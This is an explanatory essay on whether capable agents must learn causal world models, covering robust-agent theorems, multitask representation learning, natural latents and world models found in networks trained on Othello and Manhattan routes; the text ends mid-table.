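*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a short early paper, gives a numerical example in which a decision influences a variable B, which may or may not influence another variable, A. The decision and A can each be 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 if they match. An observer sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A to 1. The agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, so A must be 0 with probability 0.7 when B is set to 0. The same procedure with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B influences A.

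In the workshop version, this extension requires the observer to already know the graph immediately around the decision and the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects. In the frog example, the observer would need to know in advance how a jump changes the frog's position, and would recover only what lies beyond that. Those immediate effects are a large part of what the 2025 theorem on general agents recovers. The workshop version also covers only optimal agents and leaves imperfect ones to further work.

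Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the method to several agents in one environment. If one of them copes with every shift, an observer can use its choices to recover the causal model and then work out the best policies for the others.

### How many changes an agent must handle

The theorem requires the agent to perform well under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable. The proof covers each variable in turn, with the others fixed in every possible combination. With ten yes-or-no variables that all directly affect the payoff, there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 such cases, and with twenty there are more than ten million. In each case, the observer must also find the mixture at which the agent switches decisions.

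The theorem assumes that an animal would choose well in any of these situations, though no animal meets them all. That assumption is hard to justify from a limited history. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same definition of an agent and calls an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every shift. This idealisation is useful, but it doesn't describe real animals or people.

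Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does but can't experiment on the patients to learn how to assess their risks. To do well after any such move, the doctor must know how the relevant diseases, symptoms and side effects influence one another. A doctor who only ever meets three treatments could manage with much less knowledge, such as a separate rule for each.

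Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer shifts to reveal partial causal knowledge, and the example of the pools supports this. To cope with the farmer, the frog must know whether the water stays fresh without algae, but its success doesn't show much of what it knows about the rest of the pond. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people also frequently use incomplete and approximate causal models, which can still guide their actions well. The theorem is most convincing in this weaker form, that an agent must know the causes behind the changes it can handle.

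Even that much can be impossible to learn from observation alone. A frog that had watched a million undisturbed pools would know the table accurately but, without further assumptions, couldn't tell which way the arrow points. No training method based only on such observations could reliably prepare it for the farmer. Observing a change can help, even if nobody reveals the best action. If a flood alters the salinity and the algae then change, salt probably influences algae. The theorem covers only agents that must choose well immediately after a change. An agent that can experiment first needs less knowledge in advance.

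### Whether the agent knows what has changed

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the theorem gives the agent direct access to each intervention. Real agents have to infer changes from what they observe. The post also calls the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading because the agent need not use the model that an observer recovers, which is also true of the 2025 theorem.

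Richens and Everitt argue that telling an agent about the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that does well without this information could receive it and ignore it, so the theorem would still apply. The logic is sound, but few agents could meet the required standard without the information. Suppose salt kills algae and the frog sees a pool with no algae. It should leave if the pool is undisturbed and drink if the farmer has been there. If the frog can't tell these cases apart, it can't make the best choice in both, even with a perfect causal model.

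The frog then needs evidence about what has happened as well as knowledge of causes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way to combine them. The agent starts with a causal model and assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible shift. It updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. This shows how an agent could use a causal model to handle unannounced changes, but it doesn't show that every successful agent must do so.

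But an agent doesn't have to identify every change. In Yamin and colleagues' work, agents must remember clues about which environment they are in, but two environments count as equivalent for control if the same actions are nearly optimal in both for every relevant goal. If algae control the salinity, a frog at a pool without algae should leave whether or not the farmer has been there, so it doesn't need to find out.

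## When learning many tasks recovers shared structure

The theorems about general and robust agents show what a successful agent must know, but not how it could learn this from limited experience. In multitask learning, a learner sees examples from several tasks and fits one shared representation, plus a small separate part for each task. If the tasks depend on the same few features of the world, the shared representation may come to match those features.

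### Two goals and a plane

In the simplest model, each input is a list of d numbers, but the tasks depend on only r weighted sums of them. Each task weights those r sums in its own way.

Suppose a frog's senses give three readings for each pool, x₁, x₂ and x₃, so d = 3. All its payoffs depend on just two features, salinity (z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) and warmth (z₂ = x₃), so r = 2. One goal has the payoff 2z₁ + z₂, which equals 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂ + x₃. From enough examples, the frog can learn these three weights, which define a single direction in the space of readings. But the frog can't tell from these weights alone that salinity and warmth are separate features.

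Another goal has the payoff z₁ − z₂, or 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − x₃. It has a different direction, so the two directions define a plane. The weights of every goal that depends only on salinity and warmth lie in this plane, so the frog needs to find only two numbers for its next goal instead of three. If the other goal had been 4z₁ + 2z₂, the frog would have learned nothing new about the plane. The frog also can't learn anything about 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, because this combination is at right angles to the plane and no goal uses it.

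The frog still can't tell which axes within the plane are the real ones. Let p = z₁ + z₂ and q = z₁ − z₂. The payoffs of the two goals are then 1.5p + 0.5q and q. Any goal written in terms of salinity and warmth can also be written in terms of p and q, so no number of extra goals would favour either pair. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which varied linear tasks determine the shared subspace (here, the plane) but not a particular set of axes. The learner must also know which examples belong to which task. If half of the frog's goals reward salt and the other half penalise it equally, their effects cancel in the pooled data.

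### How many examples the learner needs

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) traces the general theory to Jonathan Baxter, who in 2000 derived guarantees for learners whose tasks come from a common source and share features. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016) proved a bound on the error in a new task that shrinks as 1/√t + 1/√m, where t is the number of training tasks and m is the number of examples of the new task. More examples of each training task don't improve this bound. Yet engineers often train a network on one large collection of labelled photographs, then retrain only its last layers for a new purpose with little data.

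Two groups, one of them led by Tripuraneni and the other by Du, got around this limit in 2020 for linear tasks. They assumed that the inputs have the same distribution in every task and that the tasks are sufficiently varied. Tripuraneni and colleagues then extended the approach to other models. For yes-or-no tasks whose odds depend on r shared linear features, they prove that the excess loss on a new task is, with high probability, at most

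(1/ν) × (√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The excess loss is the average penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions, minus the penalty that the true rule would incur. As before, d is the number of inputs, r the number of shared features, t the number of training tasks and m the number of examples of the new task. Here n is the number of examples of each training task, and ν measures task diversity.

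The last term is the error from learning how the new task weights the shared features. Without the training tasks, the corresponding bound would be √(d/m). With 1,000 inputs and ten shared features, a learner that already has a good representation therefore needs about a hundredth as many examples for the same guarantee. The terms in brackets account for errors in the representation. One of them, √(r/n), does not shrink as the number of tasks grows, because every training task adds r weights to estimate.

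Tasks are diverse if together they depend on every direction in the shared structure. In this model, ν is the average squared weight that the training tasks give to the shared direction they use least. If one task depends only on salinity and another only on warmth, each with a weight of 1, ν is 0.5. If both tasks give salinity a weight of 1, but one gives warmth a weight of 0.1 and the other −0.1, ν is 0.01, and the terms in brackets count fifty times as much as in the first example. If every task weights the two features in the same proportion, ν is 0 and there is no guarantee, however many tasks there are.

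For more general models, Tripuraneni and colleagues call a set of training tasks diverse if any representation that causes an average loss of c on them causes a loss of at most c/ν + ε on the worst new task, where ε is a small allowance. Whether a set is diverse therefore depends on which new tasks are considered. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies a similar definition to networks that learn a task from examples in their input. A network trained on few tasks may gain little on a new one, even if it makes no avoidable errors on the training tasks.

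These bounds assume that the learner finds the best fit to its data and that the true representation is among those it can choose. They also measure a representation only by the predictions it supports, so the frog can satisfy them equally well with salinity and warmth or with p and q.

### When sparse goals fix the axes

A variable is identifiable if unlimited data and a perfect fit would determine it, possibly only up to a stated transformation. In the frog's case, the data determine salinity and warmth up to a linear map, which can stretch and mix them but keeps straight lines straight. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) reported experiments in which training one network on several tasks seemed to encourage separate internal variables for separate features. Since mixed variables predict just as well as separate ones, such an effect would have to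 come from the form of the tasks or the way networks learn.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that tasks can fix the axes if each depends on only a few features. Suppose one of the frog's goals depends only on salinity and another only on warmth. If its internal variables are z₁ and z₂, it needs only one of them for each goal, but if they are p and q, it needs both for each goal, since z₁ = (p + q)/2 and z₂ = (p − q)/2. A learner that uses as few variables as possible for each task will therefore learn salinity and warmth, though it may list them in either order and measure them on any scale, including a reversed one.

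The theorem has demanding conditions. It assumes infinitely many tasks, and for every feature, the tasks that ignore it must together use all the others. This second condition fails if every goal that depends on warmth also depends on salinity. The frog could then replace warmth with the sum z₁ + z₂ without needing more variables, because a goal such as 2z₁ + 3z₂ takes two variables either way. The weights must also vary across tasks. If most goals used salinity and warmth in equal proportions, the frog could use fewer variables overall by storing their sum.

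Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. The label in each task was a weighted sum of a few properties of the scene, plus noise. Networks trained with a penalty that favours using few variables recovered the properties well at suitable penalty strengths, even when the properties were strongly correlated. A rival method that assumes the properties are independent did much worse when they were strongly correlated. But it is hard to choose the strength of the penalty, because accuracy on new examples can't be used to tell whether the learned variables mix several properties together. The researchers could check for mixing by comparing the variables with the known properties, but this isn't possible when the properties are unknown.

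Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, drop the assumption that tasks depend on the features linearly. Their model must account for the tasks and everything the learner observes. They prove that a penalty on the number of variables per task then separates the group of relevant features from the irrelevant ones. Within the group, the learner recovers the features only up to an invertible function, so it may mix salinity with warmth and distort distances. Without the penalty, the model may use more variables for a task than it needs. In one test with images of cats, the variables for wearing glasses, a hat or a tie also changed irrelevant properties such as colour unless the researchers applied the penalty. The guarantee requires unlimited data, and they leave open how much is enough.

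### Locating a state from many judgements

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024), each task is a yes-or-no question about whether a hidden point in D dimensions lies on a particular side of a straight boundary. An agent receives a series of noisy observations of the point, scrambled by a fixed function. It must then answer all the tasks at once, giving for each the probability that the answer is yes.

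Suppose the frog looks at a pool four times, and each look measures salinity and warmth with a standard error of 0.2. The average of the four looks has a standard error of 0.1. If the frog gives a probability of 0.84 that salinity is above 0.2, its salinity estimate must be about 0.3, one standard error above the boundary. If it gives a probability of 0.31 that warmth is above 0.1, its warmth estimate must be about 0.05, half a standard error below the boundary. An observer can therefore work out both of the frog's estimates from its two answers.

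In general, if Yᵢ is the probability that the agent gives for task i,

cᵢ · μ − bᵢ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Yᵢ).

Here μ is the agent's estimate of the point, cᵢ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, bᵢ is the boundary's offset, σ is the noise in each observation, and t is now the number of observations. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. Each task therefore gives the estimate's distance from one boundary, and D boundaries facing in independent directions are enough to locate it. This is why the theorem requires at least as many tasks as dimensions. It also requires noise, because without it a perfect agent would answer 0 or 1, which shows which side of the boundary the point is on but not how far away it is.

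Vafidis and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such tasks. To test how the networks represented a two-dimensional point, they fitted a linear decoder to the internal states for three quarters of the plane and tried it on the remaining quarter. Across five recurrent networks, the decoder typically explained 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% when it was fitted on all four. This shows that the internal states had a regular geometry. It doesn't show that the networks could handle unfamiliar points, because they had trained on the whole plane. Decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once there were at least as many. More noise during training also helped. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise matched others trained on about twelve, though the networks with extra noise answered less accurately during training.

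This result shows that the network does more than keep different points distinct, since a relabelling that scrambled the points would also do that but would defeat a linear decoder. However, the result doesn't single out one pair of axes. Vafidis and colleagues show that with many randomly placed boundaries, the internal directions for the different features end up at right angles. But if a representation preserves angles, any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane, such as p and q, will also be at right angles inside the network.

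The networks also had to answer every question on every trial. Vafidis and colleagues argue that networks which perform one task at a time, depending on context, typically don't form such representations. So a frog's many goals may have less effect if they arise at different times in its life than if it has to judge every pool against all of them at once.

### One task with many classes

A single task can have the same effect if it distinguishes enough classes. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) study ordinary classification, in which a network learns to assign each input to one of several classes. They assume that the true features of each input form a point z on a sphere, that the points of class c cluster around a centre v_c with tightness κ, and that no two points produce the same input.

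For two equally common classes c and c′, the log-odds that a point belongs to c and not c′ are

κ (v_c − v_c′) · z,

which is a linear function of z. A network that classifies as well as possible must reproduce these log-odds. Since its last layer is also linear, each pair of classes imposes one linear condition on its internal variables, much as each goal did for the frog. If the centres spread out in all directions, the conditions together force the internal variables to be a linear function of the true ones. In d dimensions, this requires at least d + 1 classes.

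The table shows how much of the variance in the true features a linear decoder could explain in simulations with 1,000 samples.

| Dimensions | Classes | Tightness (κ) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

Recovery was weakest when the points clustered tightly, probably because the class labels then give little information about where a point lies within its cluster. When the researchers replaced the assumed distribution with others, the figure was 99.6% for a normal distribution and 85.4% for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

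Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the object in images from 3D Shapes and similar collections, then tried to decode other properties. For 3D Shapes, the object's decoded size had a correlation of 0.99 with its true size, compared with 0.21 when the decoder used raw pixels. The theorem doesn't explain this result. The collection contains every shape in every size, so size doesn't help to identify the shape, and the classes don't vary along that dimension. The network may have kept information about size because training didn't remove it. A comparison with untrained networks could help to test this, but they made that comparison only in a separate experiment with photographs.

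### Whether the structure belongs to the world

In the experiments with hidden points and weighted scene properties, the researchers built the tasks from the same features that the networks then recovered. These experiments test the mathematics, but they don't show that the goals of animals or the tasks people give to machines have the same form.

A learner can also recover structure that exists only in its tasks. Suppose a keeper trains a frog on a hundred tasks that all depend on an index he made up: salinity plus the number of white pebbles. The frog will learn the index efficiently, and the bounds will hold, although nothing in the pools connects salt with pebbles. High task diversity doesn't prevent this, because ν measures how well the tasks cover the features they share, not how well those features describe the pools. A better test is to try the representation on problems the keeper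 didn't design, such as predicting which pools will freeze first. Salinity should help with that, but the pebble count would only add noise.

People choose most of the tasks that machines learn from, and these tend to use human categories. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that the "ground truth" in their theory depends partly on what the practitioner considers interpretable. Reizinger and colleagues tested networks trained on photographs against features that people had annotated, and they say these features are probably not the true variables behind the images. When a network trained on human labels develops variables that people recognise, the labels may be the reason.

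Reizinger and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Their theorem also covers training in which every image has its own arbitrary label, so the labels carry no human categories. In simulations of this kind with five dimensions and 100 clusters, a linear decoder recovered about 99% of the variance. However, the network learns to give the same label to altered versions of an image, such as a cropped copy. People choose those alterations, so they decide which differences the network should ignore.

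Another problem is shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Suppose every salty pool the frog has met had a white crust, thicker where the water was saltier. A frog that perceived only the crust could lay eggs, find larvae and pursue every other goal as well as one that perceived salt. Giving it more goals would not reveal the difference. The theorem on sparse tasks guarantees a match only for inputs that can occur in those tasks, and the bounds on new tasks assume the inputs keep the same distribution. To tell salt from crust, the frog needs different surroundings, such as a salty pool where rain has washed the crust away.

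Varied goals can help an agent learn shared structure when each goal has its own shortcut. A frog with ten goals could rely on a different cue for each, such as reeds, which usually mark good pools for eggs, or shade, which usually marks good pools for larvae. But it would then have to represent ten variables. Salinity alone would work for all ten goals, so a frog that can represent only a few variables has a reason to prefer it.

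Reizinger and colleagues decoded information about shape from networks trained on photographs, and they suggest that ordinary training may reduce reliance on shortcuts. But a decoder can recover shape information even from a network that classifies images mostly by texture.

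## Whether different agents arrive at the same concepts

A network trained on human labels may develop familiar variables because people chose the labels. Another possible explanation is that the structure of the world tends to lead people, animals and machines to summarise it in the same ways. John Wentworth set out this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He is interested in it because, if it is true, AI systems will learn roughly the concepts that people use, which would make it easier to specify what people want from them.

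Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, which he calls abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to what happens far away. For example, when balls bounce in a box, a small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision until the positions are unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these help to predict the box's later behaviour. Similarly, a gear contains many moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's rotation angle.

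The other two claims are about minds. Convergence means that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries, and human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Neither follows from abstractability. Some agents might need details that the summaries leave out, or machines might all converge on summaries that people have no words for. Wentworth expected all three claims to need empirical tests, and convergence to need theorems as well.

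### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses in its model to explain what it observes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a kind of latent variable that different agents should be able to translate into each other's terms.

Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report, and fill the rest of their pages with unrelated local news. Let X₁ and X₂ be the contents of the two papers and Λ the agency report. Λ satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the papers are independent once Λ is known:

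P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The other is redundancy, which means that either paper alone is enough to recover Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The full text of the first paper mediates, but nobody could recover it from the second. The headline of the agency report is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the papers also share the rest of the report. With more than two observables, Wentworth and Lorell require that Λ be recoverable from each one alone. A weaker version requires only that Λ be recoverable when any one observable is missing.

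Physical examples are usually approximate. Two large jars of water from opposite ends of a well-mixed pond have nearly the same salinity, and knowing the positions of the salt ions in one jar gives no further information about the other. Temperature plays the same role for separate regions of a gas. There are two errors, both measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that the observables still share once Λ is known, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one observable, H(Λ | Xᵢ).

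For example, a drawer contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and two people toss it in turn. Given which coin was picked, their results are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Each person starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. Tossing it once reduces this to 0.47 bits, and tossing it eleven times reduces it to about 0.0015 bits. The identity of the coin is therefore a poor natural latent over single tosses but an excellent one over batches of eleven. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two batches of 500.

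### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to tell them apart. Each agent's model has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but the models may otherwise be completely different. They prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

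Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But Alice can calculate her latent from either observable and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it provides no further information about X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she can recover it from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so to guarantee that her latent is a function of his, she must be able to recover it from each observable alone.

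If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion:

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red bounds the redundancy errors of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Suppose Alice thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", while Bob thinks in terms of the exact bias. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves it.

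Bob can therefore express Alice's concept almost perfectly, but she can't express his, because the exact bias can't be worked out from "mostly heads". Her concept is redundant but not a mediator, which is enough for translation in one direction. If both agents use natural latents, translation works in both directions, and each latent is a relabelling of the other, though the relabelling need not preserve order.

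Alice and Bob's concepts could agree and still be inaccurate. The theorem would apply just as well if they made the same false predictions about the pond, so it supports a link between their concepts and the world only to the extent that their predictions are right. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

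### Redundancy and variety of goals

The theorem doesn't show that agents will use natural latents, since Bob's latent could be a complete record of everything he has seen. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that agents will use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system with limited capacity has reason to use it to predict one observable from another. It is also the largest variable that each observable reveals, so it suits a system that must keep working when some of its inputs are unreliable.

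*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* argues that when a summary has to predict several things, information they share can be more useful than information about only one of them. Suppose a frog can remember one bit about ten pools on the same river. There is a 50% chance of a flood, which would affect all the pools, and each pool independently has a 50% chance of having a heron. Remembering whether there is a flood gives the frog one bit of information about every pool, while remembering whether a particular pool has a heron gives it one bit about that pool alone.

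None of these reasons depends on the agent's goals. According to the argument from flexible goals, an agent must keep any distinction that one of its goals depends on, even if that distinction shows up in only one place. A natural latent instead contains the distinctions that show up in several places, whether or not any goal depends on them.

The two ideas fit together when an agent doesn't yet know its goals but knows they will concern something distant. Wentworth's repaired good regulator theorem, in which a regulator stores a summary before it learns which game it must play, provides the link. Let X be what a frog observes at the near end of a pond and S the state of the far end, where it will later have to act. If Λ is a natural latent over X and S, mediation implies that

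P(S | X) = P(S | Λ).

The frog therefore loses nothing by storing only Λ. Because of redundancy, it could also read Λ from the far end. Different values of Λ must therefore correspond to different states there, and the frog's beliefs about S must differ too. If its games are varied enough to reward every such difference, and it stores as little as possible, its memory will keep exactly the distinctions in Λ.

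A toad playing entirely different games would store the same distinctions, provided its games also concerned the far end and were varied enough. This is probably the best case for convergence among agents with different purposes. In 2021, Wentworth mentioned varying an agent's goals as a promising route to such theorems, although he didn't know what they should state.

Two parts of a system can be far apart in time as well as space. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which some features persist while the rest change until they are unrelated to their starting values. The persistent features are an approximate natural latent between the present and the future. For example, a frog that returns to a pond next month may benefit from knowing today's salinity, but not from knowing today's ripples.

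However, an agent that kept only the natural latents would fail at goals that depend on local details. A frog that has laid its eggs under a particular pebble has to remember which one, even though nothing far away depends on it. Likewise, a safe's combination may be written on only one scrap of paper and be useless for predicting anything else, but anyone who wants to open the safe needs it.

There are also far more natural latents than any agent could track, since every pond has a salinity and every bent coin has a bias. An agent's location and goals affect which ones are worth learning. Two agents in the same environment may therefore share few concepts, even if they would agree about any part of it that both had studied. One reply is that some latents extend over much more of the world than others. The features that cats share, for example, appear wherever there are cats, so many agents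 are likely to come across them.

### Whether real systems meet the conditions

Exact natural latents are rare, because they require part of one observable to match part of another every time. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. No latent satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions exactly. A latent that never varies has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, and a copy of one station's report has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched numerically in cases like this one for latents that could be recovered from each report, and found that the better of these two options was about the best available. If the stations agreed on 99.9% of days, copying would leave an error of 0.011 bits.

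The natural reply is to look at larger pieces of the world. Longer records from the two stations might agree closely about the climate even though they disagree about individual days, just as eleven tosses identify a coin better than one. But the hypothesis then depends on how one divides up the world, and different agents may divide it differently. Wentworth and Lorell also give the gas only as an intuitive example and don't calculate its errors.

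A looser form of redundancy allows some uncertainty about Λ to remain, as long as each observable reveals as much about Λ as both do together. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, each shows whether the room is above or below that temperature, and this simpler variable satisfies the strict condition.

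The post claimed to prove that whenever a variable meets the looser conditions, another meets the strict ones with a comparable error. Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof, although in their searches the strict error was never more than about 1.82 times the loose one. The post now has a correction and links to a new proof from August 2026. A computer has checked the new proof, which at first allowed the error to grow by a factor of 1,771. Later versions reduced the factor to below 100. That is still too large for many purposes, since a total error of 0.01 bits could become nearly 1 bit, a bound too weak to be useful for a pair of yes-or-no observations. The translation theorem is unaffected because it assumes the strict conditions.

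In many systems, the parts also share information at several levels. Suppose ten pools lie on two rivers, with the season affecting all of them and each river affecting only its own five. No single variable can both explain everything the pools have in common and be recoverable from each pool, because a pool on one river reveals nothing about conditions on the other. *Condensation* (2025) introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory, which has similar aims to Wentworth's but allows a separate latent for each group of observables. This example would have one for the season and one for each river. Two agents whose models meet the theory's conditions exactly will agree about each latent taken together with the broader ones above it.

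### Whether the same predictions imply the same concepts

Two models can make identical predictions using entirely different internal variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. The translation theorem identifies a class of concepts that avoid this problem if the agents agree exactly in their predictions about the observables in question, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

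Real agents never agree exactly, and Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how badly the result can fail when they don't. In its example, a line carries a random message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the line works, so for her the message is a natural latent between the input and the output. Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, so for him the natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, but their latents differ by a million bits.

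Readers of the post questioned whether this is a fault, since a little evidence can rightly change a person's whole view of a system. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is an enormous disagreement in ordinary terms. Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob doesn't, so their different concepts aren't surprising. The example is better evidence against this measure of closeness than against the hypothesis.

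However, it does leave a gap in the theory, which the post partly repairs by having the agents build their latents by redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. Alice's and Bob's latents would still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implied about the line would differ by only about 100 bits. The post proves a similar general result, with a bound that gets worse as the number of observables grows.

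The requirement that the agents share observables matters more in the dispute about perception. If one frog's percepts are a relabelling of another's, the theorem still applies once the labels are matched. But if one frog's percepts don't distinguish fresh water from brine, that frog makes no predictions about salinity, so the two frogs don't make the same predictions. The theorem therefore can't show that evolution would have given them the same percepts.

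Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds converge on the same concepts because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which requires them to already have a short list of things the words might mean. This is good evidence that people share many concepts, but people also share senses, bodies and much of their experience, which could explain the overlap. Even so, speakers of different languages and people in different academic fields define some concepts differently. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between trained neural networks, but these depend on what the researchers measured and on the data the networks had in common.

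### Values and unnatural categories

Another objection to human-compatibility is that people's values may pick out categories that have no other basis in the world. For the frog, "good for eggs" is such a category. Suppose that a third of ponds are fresh, a third middling and a third briny, that only middling ponds suit the eggs, and that two jars from the same pond always match. Either jar is enough to tell whether the pond is good for eggs, so the category is redundant. But it doesn't mediate between the jars, because two jars from a bad pond are equally likely to be both fresh or both briny, and so still share one bit of information. Two thirds of ponds are bad, so the average mediation error is two thirds of a bit, and the category is not a natural latent.

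Salinity is a natural latent in this example, and "good for eggs" is a function of it. A toad that tracked salinity would have no reason to group fresh ponds with briny ones, but it could easily learn the frog's category if someone told it which salinities counted. This is the most plausible reply to the objection. Wentworth claims that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. Another agent could have all these concepts without knowing which combinations people value, and without valuing them itself.

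The reply doesn't cover everything people care about. Someone may treasure a grandmother's ring and not want a perfect copy, although the two differ only in their history. If that history has left no trace anywhere, no observation can reveal it, so it can't be redundant. But people's interest in such things often leaves traces of its own, such as photographs, insurance papers and other people's memories. So many people act on money and national borders that an agent could learn about them by observing almost any town. An attachment that nobody has mentioned leaves much less for another agent to find.

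## What trained networks turn out to represent

Researchers can test the argument from flexible goals more directly on artificial neural networks than on animals, because they choose the tasks, know the true state of the world and can inspect the trained network. Several of the networks described here learned a single broad task, predicting the next item in a sequence.

### An Othello board inside a network

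In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, without the board or the rules. Its most probable next move was illegal in 93% of cases before training and 0.01% afterwards. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

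The researchers then trained decoders to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear decoder was wrong for at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or more for an untrained network. A more flexible decoder was wrong for only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26% for an untrained network.

Since a network may contain information without using it, Li and colleagues also altered the internal activity until it decoded as a board with one square changed. They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in play and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the alteration had made no difference. The method worked just as well for 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach. This is good evidence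 that the network used something like a board to predict moves.

Researchers often call such a representation a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, so the term here refers to the state of the board, not to a transition function. It is less clear whether the mapping is linear. Li and colleagues concluded that it was nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same network.

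### Good routes on an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves over a whole game depends on the entire board, even though it sounds like one narrow goal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea exact for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, once redundant states are merged, for any two states some sequence of steps is legal from one but not the other. A network that always identifies exactly the legal next steps must therefore distinguish all the states.

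A network whose predictions are almost always right need not have an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and treats every column as open is right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full.

Researchers trained three networks on journeys through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and the compass directions of the streets in between. The first network learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and the third from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

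The table shows three other measures. The first is how often a linear decoder could read the current intersection from the network's internal activity. The second is how often the network allowed the same continuations after two journeys that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The third uses pairs of journeys that had reached different intersections or had different destinations. It is the share of continuations legal for only one journey in a pair that the network also treated as legal for only that journey.

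| Training data | Intersection decoded | Same state recognised | Different states told apart |
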